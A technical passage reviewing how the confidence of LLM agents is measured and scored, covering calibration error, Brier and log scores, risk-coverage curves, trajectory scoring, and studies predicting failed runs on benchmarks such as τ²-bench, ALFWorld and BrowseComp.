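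ECE depends on how the runs are binned. For the original eight scores, it is 0.08 with two bins, 0.09 with five and 0.23 with ten. With ten bins, each occupied bin holds only one or two runs, so its success rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and chance variation looks like miscalibration. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of runs instead of equal widths. Lin and colleagues point out that such choices can change which method ranks best.

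Small samples also push ECE upwards, because it averages absolute gaps between confidence and observed success rate, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose every run in a bin has a true success probability of 0.8 and a stated confidence of 0.8. Calibration is perfect, yet the average gap is about 0.10 with ten runs in the bin, 0.03 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000.

ECE also doesn't measure how well forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures, however large the sample. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give an example in which half of the runs have a 20% chance of success and the other half 80%. Forecasting each run's true chance gives an ECE of zero, and so does forecasting the base rate of 50% for every run, but the Brier score is 0.16 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

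### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If a run has a true success probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one that achieves the best result. ECE is not strictly proper, since the uninformative 50% does as well as the truth.

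In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. Group the runs by confidence, with $n_k$ runs and a success rate of $\bar{y}_k$ in the group with confidence $c_k$, and write $\bar{y}$ for the overall success rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

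The reliability term raises the Brier score when forecasts are miscalibrated. The resolution term lowers it when forecasts sort runs into groups with different success rates. The base-rate term is the Brier score of a forecast that always predicts the overall success rate.

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 50 runs, of which 80% succeed, and 50% confidence in another 50, of which 40% succeed. Both stated confidences are ten points too high, so the reliability term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The overall success rate is 60%, and each group's success rate is 20 points away from it, so the resolution term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The base-rate term is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and the Brier score is $0.01 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21$. Perfect recalibration would lower it to 0.20. Lowering it further would require a confidence score that better separates successful runs from failed ones.

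In the eight-run example, rescaling worsens reliability from 0.145 to 0.285 but leaves resolution at 0.172 and the base-rate term at 0.234, so the whole change in the Brier score comes from reliability. Reliability and resolution are both inflated because most groups contain a single run, but their difference is exact.

The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare between agents. A base-rate forecast scores 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.05 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. A Brier score of 0.10 would therefore be excellent for the first agent but worse than the base-rate forecast for the second. Reporting the base-rate forecast's score beside the method's avoids this confusion.

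Chance within a task also affects the Brier score. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether one particular answer is right from how often the model would solve the same problem. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, a forecast of 60% made beforehand is perfect, yet its expected Brier score against a single attempt is 0.24. Against the model's true success rate on the problem, it scores 0. The difference between the two scores is always the variance of the outcome, averaged over problems. Estimating the true success rate requires many attempts at each problem, which is practical for short answers but much less so for long agent runs.

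### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened: $\ln c$ if the run succeeds and $\ln(1-c)$ if it fails. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its unit is the nat. The log score is also strictly proper, but it treats confident errors much more harshly than the Brier score does:

| Confidence in a run that fails | Squared error | Log score |
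|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.7 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −9.2 |
| 100% | 1 | −∞ |

When a task fails, raising the stated probability of success from 99% to 99.99% hardly changes the squared error but doubles the log penalty. This is reasonable if the difference between one failure in 100 and one in 10,000 matters to the user. But language models often output 100% even when failure is possible, and a single such failure would make the average log penalty infinite. Researchers therefore limit the probabilities to a range just inside 0 and 1, and the choice of range can determine the result.

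The Brier score and the log score both average losses over operators with different confidence thresholds, but they weight those thresholds differently. For an operator who proceeds only when confidence is above a threshold $t$, the losses from a failure and a missed success are in the ratio $t$ to $1-t$. Averaging the losses of many operators, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, gives exactly half the Brier score. The log score is a similar average that weights each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

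### Accepting only the most confident runs

Some operators accept the most confident runs and hand the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of runs they accept, and risk is the failure rate among those. In the eight-run example, accepting the top two runs gives a risk of 0%, accepting the top four gives 25%, and accepting all eight gives 37.5%. A risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage, so operators can see how much work the agent could do alone at a failure rate they can tolerate.

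The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.235 for the eight runs, compared with 0.375 for a random order and 0.103 for a perfect one. The prediction rejection ratio puts the area on a scale where random order gets 0 and perfect order gets 1:

$$\frac{0.375 - 0.235}{0.375 - 0.103} = 0.52.$$

Another version of the ratio assumes that the person gets every rejected run right, so it divides the remaining failures by all runs instead of the accepted ones. When each run can only succeed or fail, this version always equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$, which is 0.40 here, so reporting it beside AUROC adds no information. The version that gives 0.52 is still useful beside AUROC because it gives more weight to mistakes among the most confident runs.

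Both versions depend only on the ranking, so rescaling the scores would not change either one. The unscaled area also depends on the agent's failure rate. For agents specifically, Lin and colleagues add that the curve ignores the harm of stopping partway through a task, which can leave unfinished work or a change that nobody can undo.

### Scoring the probability at every step

A single score for the finished run says little about the confidence the agent stated along the way. Raghu and colleagues therefore score a whole series of forecasts, one per step. The correct forecast at step $t$ is

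$$q_t = \Pr(\text{run succeeds} \mid \text{history up to step } t).$$

In principle, one could measure $q_t$ by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting successes. It can rise when the agent finds a useful record and fall when it makes a mistake. If $c_t$ is the stated forecast, $Y$ the final outcome and $S$ a strictly proper score for single forecasts, such as the log score, the Trajectory Proper Score is

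$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(c_t, Y).$$

The weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. By default, they decrease linearly, so early forecasts count most. In a three-step run, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the agent puts its chance of success at 60%, then 70%, then 90%, its log-based TPS is −0.39 if the run succeeds and −1.24 if it fails.

The agent maximizes its expected score by forecasting honestly at every step. Given the history so far, the expected value of $S(c_t, Y)$ is highest at $c_t = q_t$, whatever the agent states at other steps. Any other forecast lowers that expected value, and since every weight is positive, the agent can't make up the loss at another step. This holds even if the steps aren't independent.

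Averaging the forecasts before applying a proper score does not have this property. Suppose the true probability is 50% at step 1 and becomes either 70% or 30% at step 2. An honest agent's average forecast is 60% or 40%, which is ten points off either way. An agent that exaggerates at step 2, stating 90% or 10%, averages 70% or 30% and gets a better Brier score. Taking the minimum can also reward a false forecast, and taking the last forecast ignores all earlier ones.

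The proof requires weights that are fixed in advance, but the experiments set them from each run's actual length, and length can depend on the outcome. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed in two steps and the other half fail in four. The weight of step 1 is then 2/3 in successes and 2/5 in failures. The honest forecast at step 1 is 50%, but the forecast with the best expected score is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 2/3}{0.5 \times 2/3 + 0.5 \times 2/5} = 62.5\%.$$

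Giving each step number the same weight in every run, however long the run turns out to be, would remove this incentive.

### Recalibrating an agent on τ²-bench

Raghu and colleagues used TPS to show how much AUROC can miss. They ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on τ²-bench and asked it at every step for the probability that it would complete the task. Of the 201 runs with a known outcome, 44.3% succeeded, but its stated confidence was mostly near 90%, 95% or 100%.

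They recalibrated these numbers with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past forecasts and outcomes. So that no curve was tested on the data used to fit it, they split the runs in half, fitted a curve on each half and applied it to the other. The curves lowered forecasts of 90% to about 33%, 95% to 34% and 100% to 47%.

Recalibration barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.623 to 0.611, but it improved the log-based TPS from −6.351 to −0.679 nats. A base-rate forecast, which always predicts the overall success rate, scored −0.687. Because this TPS is an average log score, its exponential is a typical probability given to the actual outcome. That probability was 0.2% before recalibration, 50.7% afterwards and 50.3% for the base-rate forecast. Recalibration therefore removed a large error, but the recalibrated forecasts were hardly more informative than the overall success rate.

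The same thing happened on two question-answering benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs | AUROC before recalibration | TPS before | TPS after | TPS of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 0.701 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
| τ²-bench | 201 | 0.623 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 0.556 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |

Recalibration lowered ECE on τ²-bench from 0.537 to 0.082, but the base-rate forecast had an ECE of zero. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have favored the base-rate forecast, even though it gives every case the same probability and so cannot separate successes from failures.

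If recalibration had applied one increasing curve to one score per run, AUROC would not have changed. Raghu and colleagues attribute the small drop to using a separate curve for each half of the runs, since pooling the halves can change the order of runs from different halves. Averaging over steps can also change the order. A run with forecasts of 90%, 90% and 100% has a mean of 93%, which is lower than that of a run with 95% at every step. Recalibration changes the first run's forecasts to 33%, 33% and 47%, with a mean of 38%, and the second run's to 34%, so the first run now ranks higher.

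To rule out these effects, Raghu and colleagues also computed AUROC from the original run-level score and changed only the step forecasts used to compute TPS. TPS varied by 5.7 nats across five transformations of the forecasts, one of which compressed them all into the range from 40% to 60%. AUROC could not change because its input stayed the same.

Most of the 5.67-nat gain from recalibration comes from the log score's heavy penalty for forecasts that are certain and wrong. Raghu and colleagues capped probabilities at 0.999999, so a forecast of 100% in a failed run scores −13.8, while 95% scores −3.0. Successful runs lose almost nothing at these confidence levels, so the overall average of −6.35 implies an average of about −11.4 per failed run. If every forecast had been either 95% or 100%, the 100% forecasts would have made up about three quarters of the weight in failed runs. With a cap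 of 99%, the same forecasts would have averaged about −2.4, and recalibration would have gained about 1.7 nats instead of 5.67.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the cap. The raw confidence still scores far worse than the base rate (0.543 against 0.247) under squared error, which can't exceed 1, measured at every step. The recalibrated confidence, at 0.243, is still only slightly better than the base rate.

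### When nearly every answer gets high confidence

An AUROC above 0.5 can also come from a small minority of the scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small models 524 trivia questions and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the answers came with a confidence of 95 or more. Two models never gave a confidence below 50. The models' AUROCs were still between 0.527 and 0.683.

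This is possible because ties count as half, so the few answers with lower confidence decide the result. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, 97 answers have a confidence of 100%, and the other three have 60% and are all wrong. Those three wrong answers rank below every right answer, and the other 27 tie with every right answer. AUROC is

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 27 \times 0.5}{30} = 0.55.$$

A user could catch three of the 30 errors by checking the answers with confidence below 100%. The other 97 answers have the same score, so the user would have to check them at random to find more errors. If eight answers had low scores instead of three, and all eight were wrong, AUROC would be 0.63. The highest AUROC values in the study therefore probably come from models with less extreme confidence, or from differences between scores of 95 and 100, which the count of high-confidence answers groups together.

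Cacioli treats such confidence as invalid rather than miscalibrated, because no recalibration can separate answers that received the same number. In the five models that sometimes reported confidence below 50, between 95% and 99% of wrong answers still received at least 50. A prompt with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help. In most models, it reduced accuracy from 59–76% to below 5%.

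The study tested only small models on single questions with one simple numerical prompt, so it does not show that verbalized confidence is always this uniform. The models seem to have some relevant information, because their average confidence was lower on harder questions. But the clustering of scores near the top of the scale resembles what Raghu and colleagues found in a larger model working as an agent. Reporting how many runs share the most common score would make this problem easy to see.

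### Calibration along the run

Lin and colleagues measured the calibration of forecasts that agents made during a run. At each step, which they call a checkpoint, the agent stated the probability that the whole run would succeed. They pooled the checkpoints of all runs and computed ECE over them with ten bins, comparing the forecasts with the runs' final outcomes.

Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld household tasks, with at most 50 steps per task. For comparison, they fitted a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone.

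| Agent | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number clearly beat stated confidence on AUROC, calibration error and Brier score. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better but was less well calibrated, and neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, most runs were so short that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495. Stated confidence ranked runs better, but its calibration error was 0.248, more than 0.2 above the step number's.

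The step number does well on ALFWorld because failing runs tend to last longer, but it gives all runs at step 20 the same prediction, so it can't distinguish those that will fail from those that will succeed. Its AUROC of 0.755 comes entirely from comparing early checkpoints with late ones. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 may partly have the same cause. If an agent becomes more confident as a run goes on, while the runs still going are increasingly those that will fail, pooling checkpoints from different steps will push AUROC below 0.5 even if confidence is uninformative at every step.

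Pooling predictions from different steps can also hide miscalibration. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence at step 1, where 95% of runs will succeed, and again at step 40, where 65% will. If the two groups are equally large, their average success rate is 80% and the pooled error is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap (mean confidence minus success rate) for different parts of the run.

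All four models were overconfident late in the run. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 12 points in steps 1 to 10 and overconfident by 42 points in steps 41 to 50. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident by 30 points early and by 83 points late. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 points at step 1 and overconfident by 32 points at step 6, although its pooled error was only 0.125. Gemini was overconfident by 25 points early and by 61 points late, but the late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints.

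Recalibrating all checkpoints with one curve does not solve this. For Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, it lowered the pooled error from 0.650 to less than 0.001 by giving almost every checkpoint the same forecast of about 11%, the success rate over all checkpoints. The recalibrated forecast had the lowest calibration error of any method tested on Llama, but its AUROC was 0.498.

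Looking only for the part of the run with the largest ECE would also be misleading. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecast with the same numbers of HotpotQA checkpoints. Its largest ECE at any step was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE, because few runs reach the late steps. The signed gap is less affected by small groups and shows whether the forecast is too high or too low.

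### Does Agentic UQ improve calibration?

Agentic UQ, in which an agent keeps its stated doubts in memory and reconsiders uncertain actions, lowers calibration error. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues report that on ALFWorld the error fell from 0.306 to 0.174 for confidence at the last step, and from 0.255 to 0.093 for the lowest confidence across all steps. On WebShop, it fell from 0.335 to 0.188 for the last step and from 0.329 to 0.210 for the lowest.

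The Brier scores are harder to interpret because the method also changes how often the agent succeeds. The third column of the table shows the Brier score a base-rate forecast would get at each success rate.

| Agent | Success rate | Base-rate Brier | Brier, last step | Brier, mean | Brier, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain ReAct | 63.6% | 0.232 | 0.258 | 0.272 | 0.236 |
| ALFWorld, Agentic UQ | 74.3% | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.198 | 0.176 |
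| WebShop, plain ReAct | 29.3% | 0.207 | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.298 |
| WebShop, Agentic UQ | 42.9% | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.236 | 0.235 |

On ALFWorld, the last-step Brier score improved by 0.040, but the base-rate forecast's score improved by 0.041. The agent's higher success rate can therefore explain the whole gain. The last step's confidence still scores worse than the base-rate forecast, and only the minimum confidence across steps scores better. On WebShop, by contrast, the higher success rate made outcomes harder to predict, so the raw Brier scores understate the improvement. Confidence there went from much worse than the base-rate forecast to slightly better.

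The last-step confidence on ALFWorld is also a real example of the problem shown by the rescaled eight runs. Its AUROC of 0.968 means it ranks successes above failures almost perfectly, yet as a probability it does worse than predicting the overall success rate for every run. Recalibrating it on other runs could probably fix this.

Reconsidering actions may add some overconfidence. A version of the method that keeps doubts in memory but never reconsiders had a last-step calibration error of 0.109 on ALFWorld, compared with 0.174 for the full method. But its success rate was also lower, at 65.7%.

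### Choosing a measure for the task

If a person reviews the most suspicious runs, only the ranking matters, so calibration makes no difference. Many tied scores do matter, because they leave part of the selection to chance. Besides AUROC, the evaluation should report the share of all failures that the review catches. The risk-coverage curve shows the failure rate among the runs that nobody reviews.

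An operator using a fixed threshold needs to know how many runs pass it and how many of those fail, measured on runs that weren't used to choose it. The scores don't have to be probabilities. After the scores of the eight runs are rescaled, an operator who used to accept scores of 0.90 or higher could accept the same runs by raising the threshold to 0.99. But the threshold stops working if the scores shift, for example after a change of model. For decisions during a run, the operator should also check the threshold separately at early and late steps.

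Calculating expected payoff does require probabilities. With the earlier stakes, a gain of 1 for accepting a success and a loss of 9 for accepting a failure, the threshold for accepting a run is a 90% probability of success. An operator using the original scores accepts two of the eight runs, both successes, for a total of +2. With the rescaled scores, the operator accepts all eight, for a total of $5 - 27 = -22$. AUROC is 0.70 for both sets of scores. A suitable evaluation would report a proper score for both the estimator and the base-rate forecast, along with the signed gap at different stages of the run. If the stakes are known, it can also report the average payoff.

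If the stakes vary within a known range, a proper score can give more weight to the thresholds in that range. Raghu and colleagues offer a family of scores in which a threshold $t$ has the weight $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. They suggest making $\alpha$ smaller than $\beta$ to emphasize overconfidence in runs that fail, and test $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$. However, their formulas imply that this choice emphasizes underconfidence in runs that succeed. It gives the most weight to a threshold of 25%, where a failure does a third as much harm as a success does good, and it penalizes complete confidence in a failure half as much as zero confidence in a success. An operator who fears failures more should make $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.

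Planning repeated attempts requires estimating a different quantity, the agent's success rate on each task. Yang, Wu and colleagues compared two ways to predict whether at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. With Qwen3-8B, predicting from the result of one attempt gave a mean squared error of 0.154. A simple model that estimated the LLM's success rate on the problem from its internal activations had an error of 0.013.

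If a task needs probabilities and the agent's are poor, recalibrating with a modest number of labelled runs can help. On Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA runs, Lin and colleagues found that recalibrating with 25 labelled runs reduced calibration error in about three quarters of their resamples, and using 200 reduced it in nearly all of them. Recalibration did not improve the ranking with any number of labels.

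## How well do these scores predict failed runs, and how early?

An operator can use a confidence score after a run to decide which results to check, or during the run to decide when to step in. Two studies from August 2026 test these uses. Bouchard and Chauhan compared token probabilities, agreement between runs and self-assessment on finished tool-use runs. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked scores step by step through long web searches. In both studies, some scores separated successes from failures fairly well once the runs had finished. Halfway through a web search, however, no score did much better than chance.

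### Finished tool-use runs

Bouchard and Chauhan gave five models 200 function-calling tasks from BFCL and the 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each model first did every task at temperature 0, where it always writes the most probable token. They tested how well the scores predicted whether this run succeeded. They then had each model repeat every task three times with some randomness to measure agreement between runs. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on the model and the tasks.

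| Family | Number of scores | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement in actions | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement in final messages | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement in outcome, judged by another model | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These averages are inflated for families with many scores. For each of the 20 combinations of model and task set, Bouchard and Chauhan picked the family's best score after seeing the results, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. If twelve scores were no better than chance, and their errors were independent and of a size typical for this study, the best of the twelve would still have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average. The real scores overlap, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it makes 0.628 less impressive. Families with a single score aren't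 inflated this way, so judged agreement in outcome, at 0.686, may be as good as agreement in actions, at 0.705.

### Token probabilities and the aggregation rule

Scores based on token probabilities were the least dependable family. Of their 240 AUROCs (twelve scores in 20 combinations), 91 were below 0.5, meaning the agent tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Many of these could be due to chance, but for 21 the whole 95% interval was below 0.5.

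Changing only how the per-turn values were combined could move a score from better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5) to worse. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan computed the probability of the complete action at each turn. The mean over all turns had an AUROC of 0.725, but the first turn's value alone had 0.228. A mean with extra weight on early turns did even better, at 0.79, so the first turn's low AUROC doesn't show that early turns are misleading in general.

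A rule that works in one domain can fail in another. With GPT-4o mini, scoring each run by the confidence of its least confident turn gave an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Using the rule learned from retail runs to reject telecom runs would have left a worse set of runs than rejecting at random.

On airline tasks, the mean token probability had an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.52, depending on the model. One possible reason for the low scores is that a stuck agent can repeat a command with near certainty. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test this explanation, but Qwen2.5-7B, the model that scored 0.17, averaged 12.8 tool calls in its failed airline runs and 6.6 in its successful ones.

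They also tried weighting the steps in the style of SAUP, which emphasizes uncertainty at steps where the run seems to be going wrong. The best of these scores averaged 0.434 over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain. The same formula without weights got 0.426, so the weights made almost no difference. The best simple rule, which used the probability of the last turn's action, averaged 0.53. This was not a reproduction of SAUP, because the runs did not record the agent's reasoning separately from its actions and nobody had labelled the states that SAUP's learned version requires.

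Stronger models did not have clearly better results. Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks and averaged each score over the run:

| Model and domain | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
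| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The last row deserves little weight, because a success rate of 96.5% on 114 tasks leaves only about four failures. Oh and colleagues also plotted average uncertainty during the runs. The curves for successes and failures did not separate clearly, and on telecom tasks uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones.

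### Comparing two versions of a model

Token probabilities partly measure how common the wording is, so a correct tool call may look doubtful only because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, correct for this by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, from before it went through reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Their score, progress advantage, is computed from

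$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{earlier}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $a$ is a token, $s$ is everything before it, and each $\pi$ is the probability that one version gives the token. Suppose the earlier version gives a token in a tool call a probability of 0.02 and the trained version gives it 0.2. The token is still improbable, but its score is positive, at $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, because training made it ten times as likely.

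Oh, Li and colleagues prove that under ideal training this ratio is proportional to the token's advantage, which is how much better the expected result is with that token than with the model's average choice. Real training only approximates this, and developers rarely release the exact version that training started from. When Oh, Li and colleagues had that version, their score picked a successful run out of 128 for each of 64 puzzles in the game Sokoban. When they used the public base model instead, the score beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

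On τ²-bench, they compared progress advantage with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same finished runs:

| Model | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, Sonnet 4.6 | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | **0.865** | 0.615 | 0.690 | **0.852** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | **0.726** | 0.678 | **0.899** |
| Qwen3-14B | **0.739** | 0.519 | 0.715 | **0.864** |
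| Olmo3-7B | **0.799** | 0.715 | **0.664** | 0.656 |

Progress advantage does better than the judge for three of four models on airline tasks but only one of four on retail tasks, where the judge is usually far ahead, although Li and colleagues present progress advantage as the better method. They also chose the aggregation rule that worked best for each application, which favours their method, but they report that a single rule for all settings still beat the other baselines.

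The improvement over ordinary token probabilities is clearer. On retail tasks, progress advantage always had an AUROC above 0.66, while the three scores based on ordinary token probabilities that Oh, Li and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.288 and 0.608. Progress advantage from one model can also score another model's runs. When they used the two versions of Gemma4-4B to score airline runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, the AUROCs were 0.754 and 0.727, about as high as when those models scored their own runs. But an operator needs the token probabilities of both versions of the scoring model, which rules out most commercial models.

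### When agreement helps

Judged agreement in outcome is the share of repeat runs that reach the same result as the original. Its AUROC was highest (0.868) for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, but fell to 0.342, worse than chance, for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks. The difference in success rates can explain this reversal, since Qwen3.5-9B succeeds on 74% of the airline tasks and GPT-4o mini on only 11% of the telecom tasks.

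Across τ²-bench, the judge considered two runs equivalent in 95% of cases when both succeeded, 22% when only one did, and 40% when both failed. Suppose these averages hold everywhere and all tasks are equally hard. With a success rate of 11%, the expected agreement scores are

$$\text{success: } 0.11 \times 0.95 + 0.89 \times 0.22 = 0.30, \qquad \text{failure: } 0.11 \times 0.22 + 0.89 \times 0.40 = 0.38.$$

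Agreement is a poor choice for an agent that usually fails, because each failed run has many other failures to agree with, which raises its score. At a success rate of 74%, a success scores 0.76 and a failure scores 0.27, but the two scores are equal at a success rate of about 20%.

Judged agreement predicts failed runs better with more repeat runs. On τ²-bench, its average AUROC rose from 0.63 with one repeat to 0.68 with three, and had not clearly levelled off.

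Self-assessment, in which the model answers "True" or "False" to whether it succeeded, worked well on BFCL, with AUROCs between 0.746 and 0.852. On airline tasks, AUROCs ranged from 0.225 to 0.659. Success rate does not explain this range, because Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of the airline tasks but had AUROCs of 0.356 and 0.659.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a baseline that only counts the agent's turns, with fewer turns meaning higher confidence. Its AUROC averaged about 0.66 over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain. The "True" or "False" self-assessment averaged about 0.59, and judged agreement, which needs three extra runs and another model, averaged 0.68. The turn count failed for some combinations, such as GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, where its AUROC was 0.40. They did not combine the turn count with the other scores, so it is unclear how much those scores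 add to the turn count.

All these scores require a finished run. For GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan also tested an agreement score that an operator could compute during the run. At each of 647 decision points, they sampled the next action five times and measured how often the samples matched the action the agent had taken. Even when they combined the scores from the whole run, AUROC was at most 0.588, and that figure is very uncertain because only 12 runs succeeded.

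### Confidence during a web search

Li and colleagues studied how early a score becomes useful. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each of five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted every question eight times, for almost 26,000 runs. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

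Stated confidence at the last step of a run predicted failure well, with AUROCs from 0.744 to 0.921 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and a mean of 0.85. Averaging stated confidence over all steps gave only about 0.71. The best score based on token probabilities, the highest entropy of any token in the run, reached about 0.70. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured agreement between the eight runs, which did worse than stated confidence on both BrowseComp sets and slightly better on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the 0.85 may reflect differences in difficulty between questions rather than differences between runs.

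To see when confidence starts to predict the outcome, Li and colleagues cut off every run of at least 11 steps at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and predicted the outcome from the run so far. No score had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. The AUROC of stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the end of the run.

Combining scores did not help much. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure to 0.62. Models trained on five uncertainty scores together did no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

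The wording of the prompt may partly explain why early scores are weak predictors. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked the agent how likely its next action was to bring relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they also tried two prompts in which they asked how likely the agent was to reach the right answer by continuing on its current path. AUROC was again low early on and rose sharply near the end. But these prompts also leave out the chance that the agent will switch to a better path. An agent could correctly give its current path a 30% chance of success, then switch to a better one and succeed.

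Live monitoring would also be harder than this test because an operator watching step 15 doesn't know whether the run will end at step 16 or step 80. Li and colleagues knew each run's final length, so they could compare all runs at their halfway points.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues explain the late rise by path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one of their examples, the agent had to name a person who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The run went as follows:

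| Step | Action | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Repeat the search with different wording | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch to a search that combines the clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
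| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

The agent's answer, Bartels, was correct. Its confidence fell for four steps as it got closer to that answer, because each score applied to a search that the agent was about to abandon or change. A monitor that stopped the agent when confidence fell below 60% would have ended the run one step before the breakthrough.

Such switches are common. Li and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The average numbers of switches per run were 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3. Human annotations of 200 runs showed that almost every switch this method found was real, but that it missed about a quarter of the real switches, so the true numbers are probably higher.

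Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Harder questions lead to more switches and might also make confidence less reliable, so Li and colleagues checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs separately by difficulty, measured by how many of the eight attempts succeeded:

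| Successful attempts | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 of 8 | 95.0% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3–5 of 8 | 86.4% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6–8 of 8 | 64.1% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

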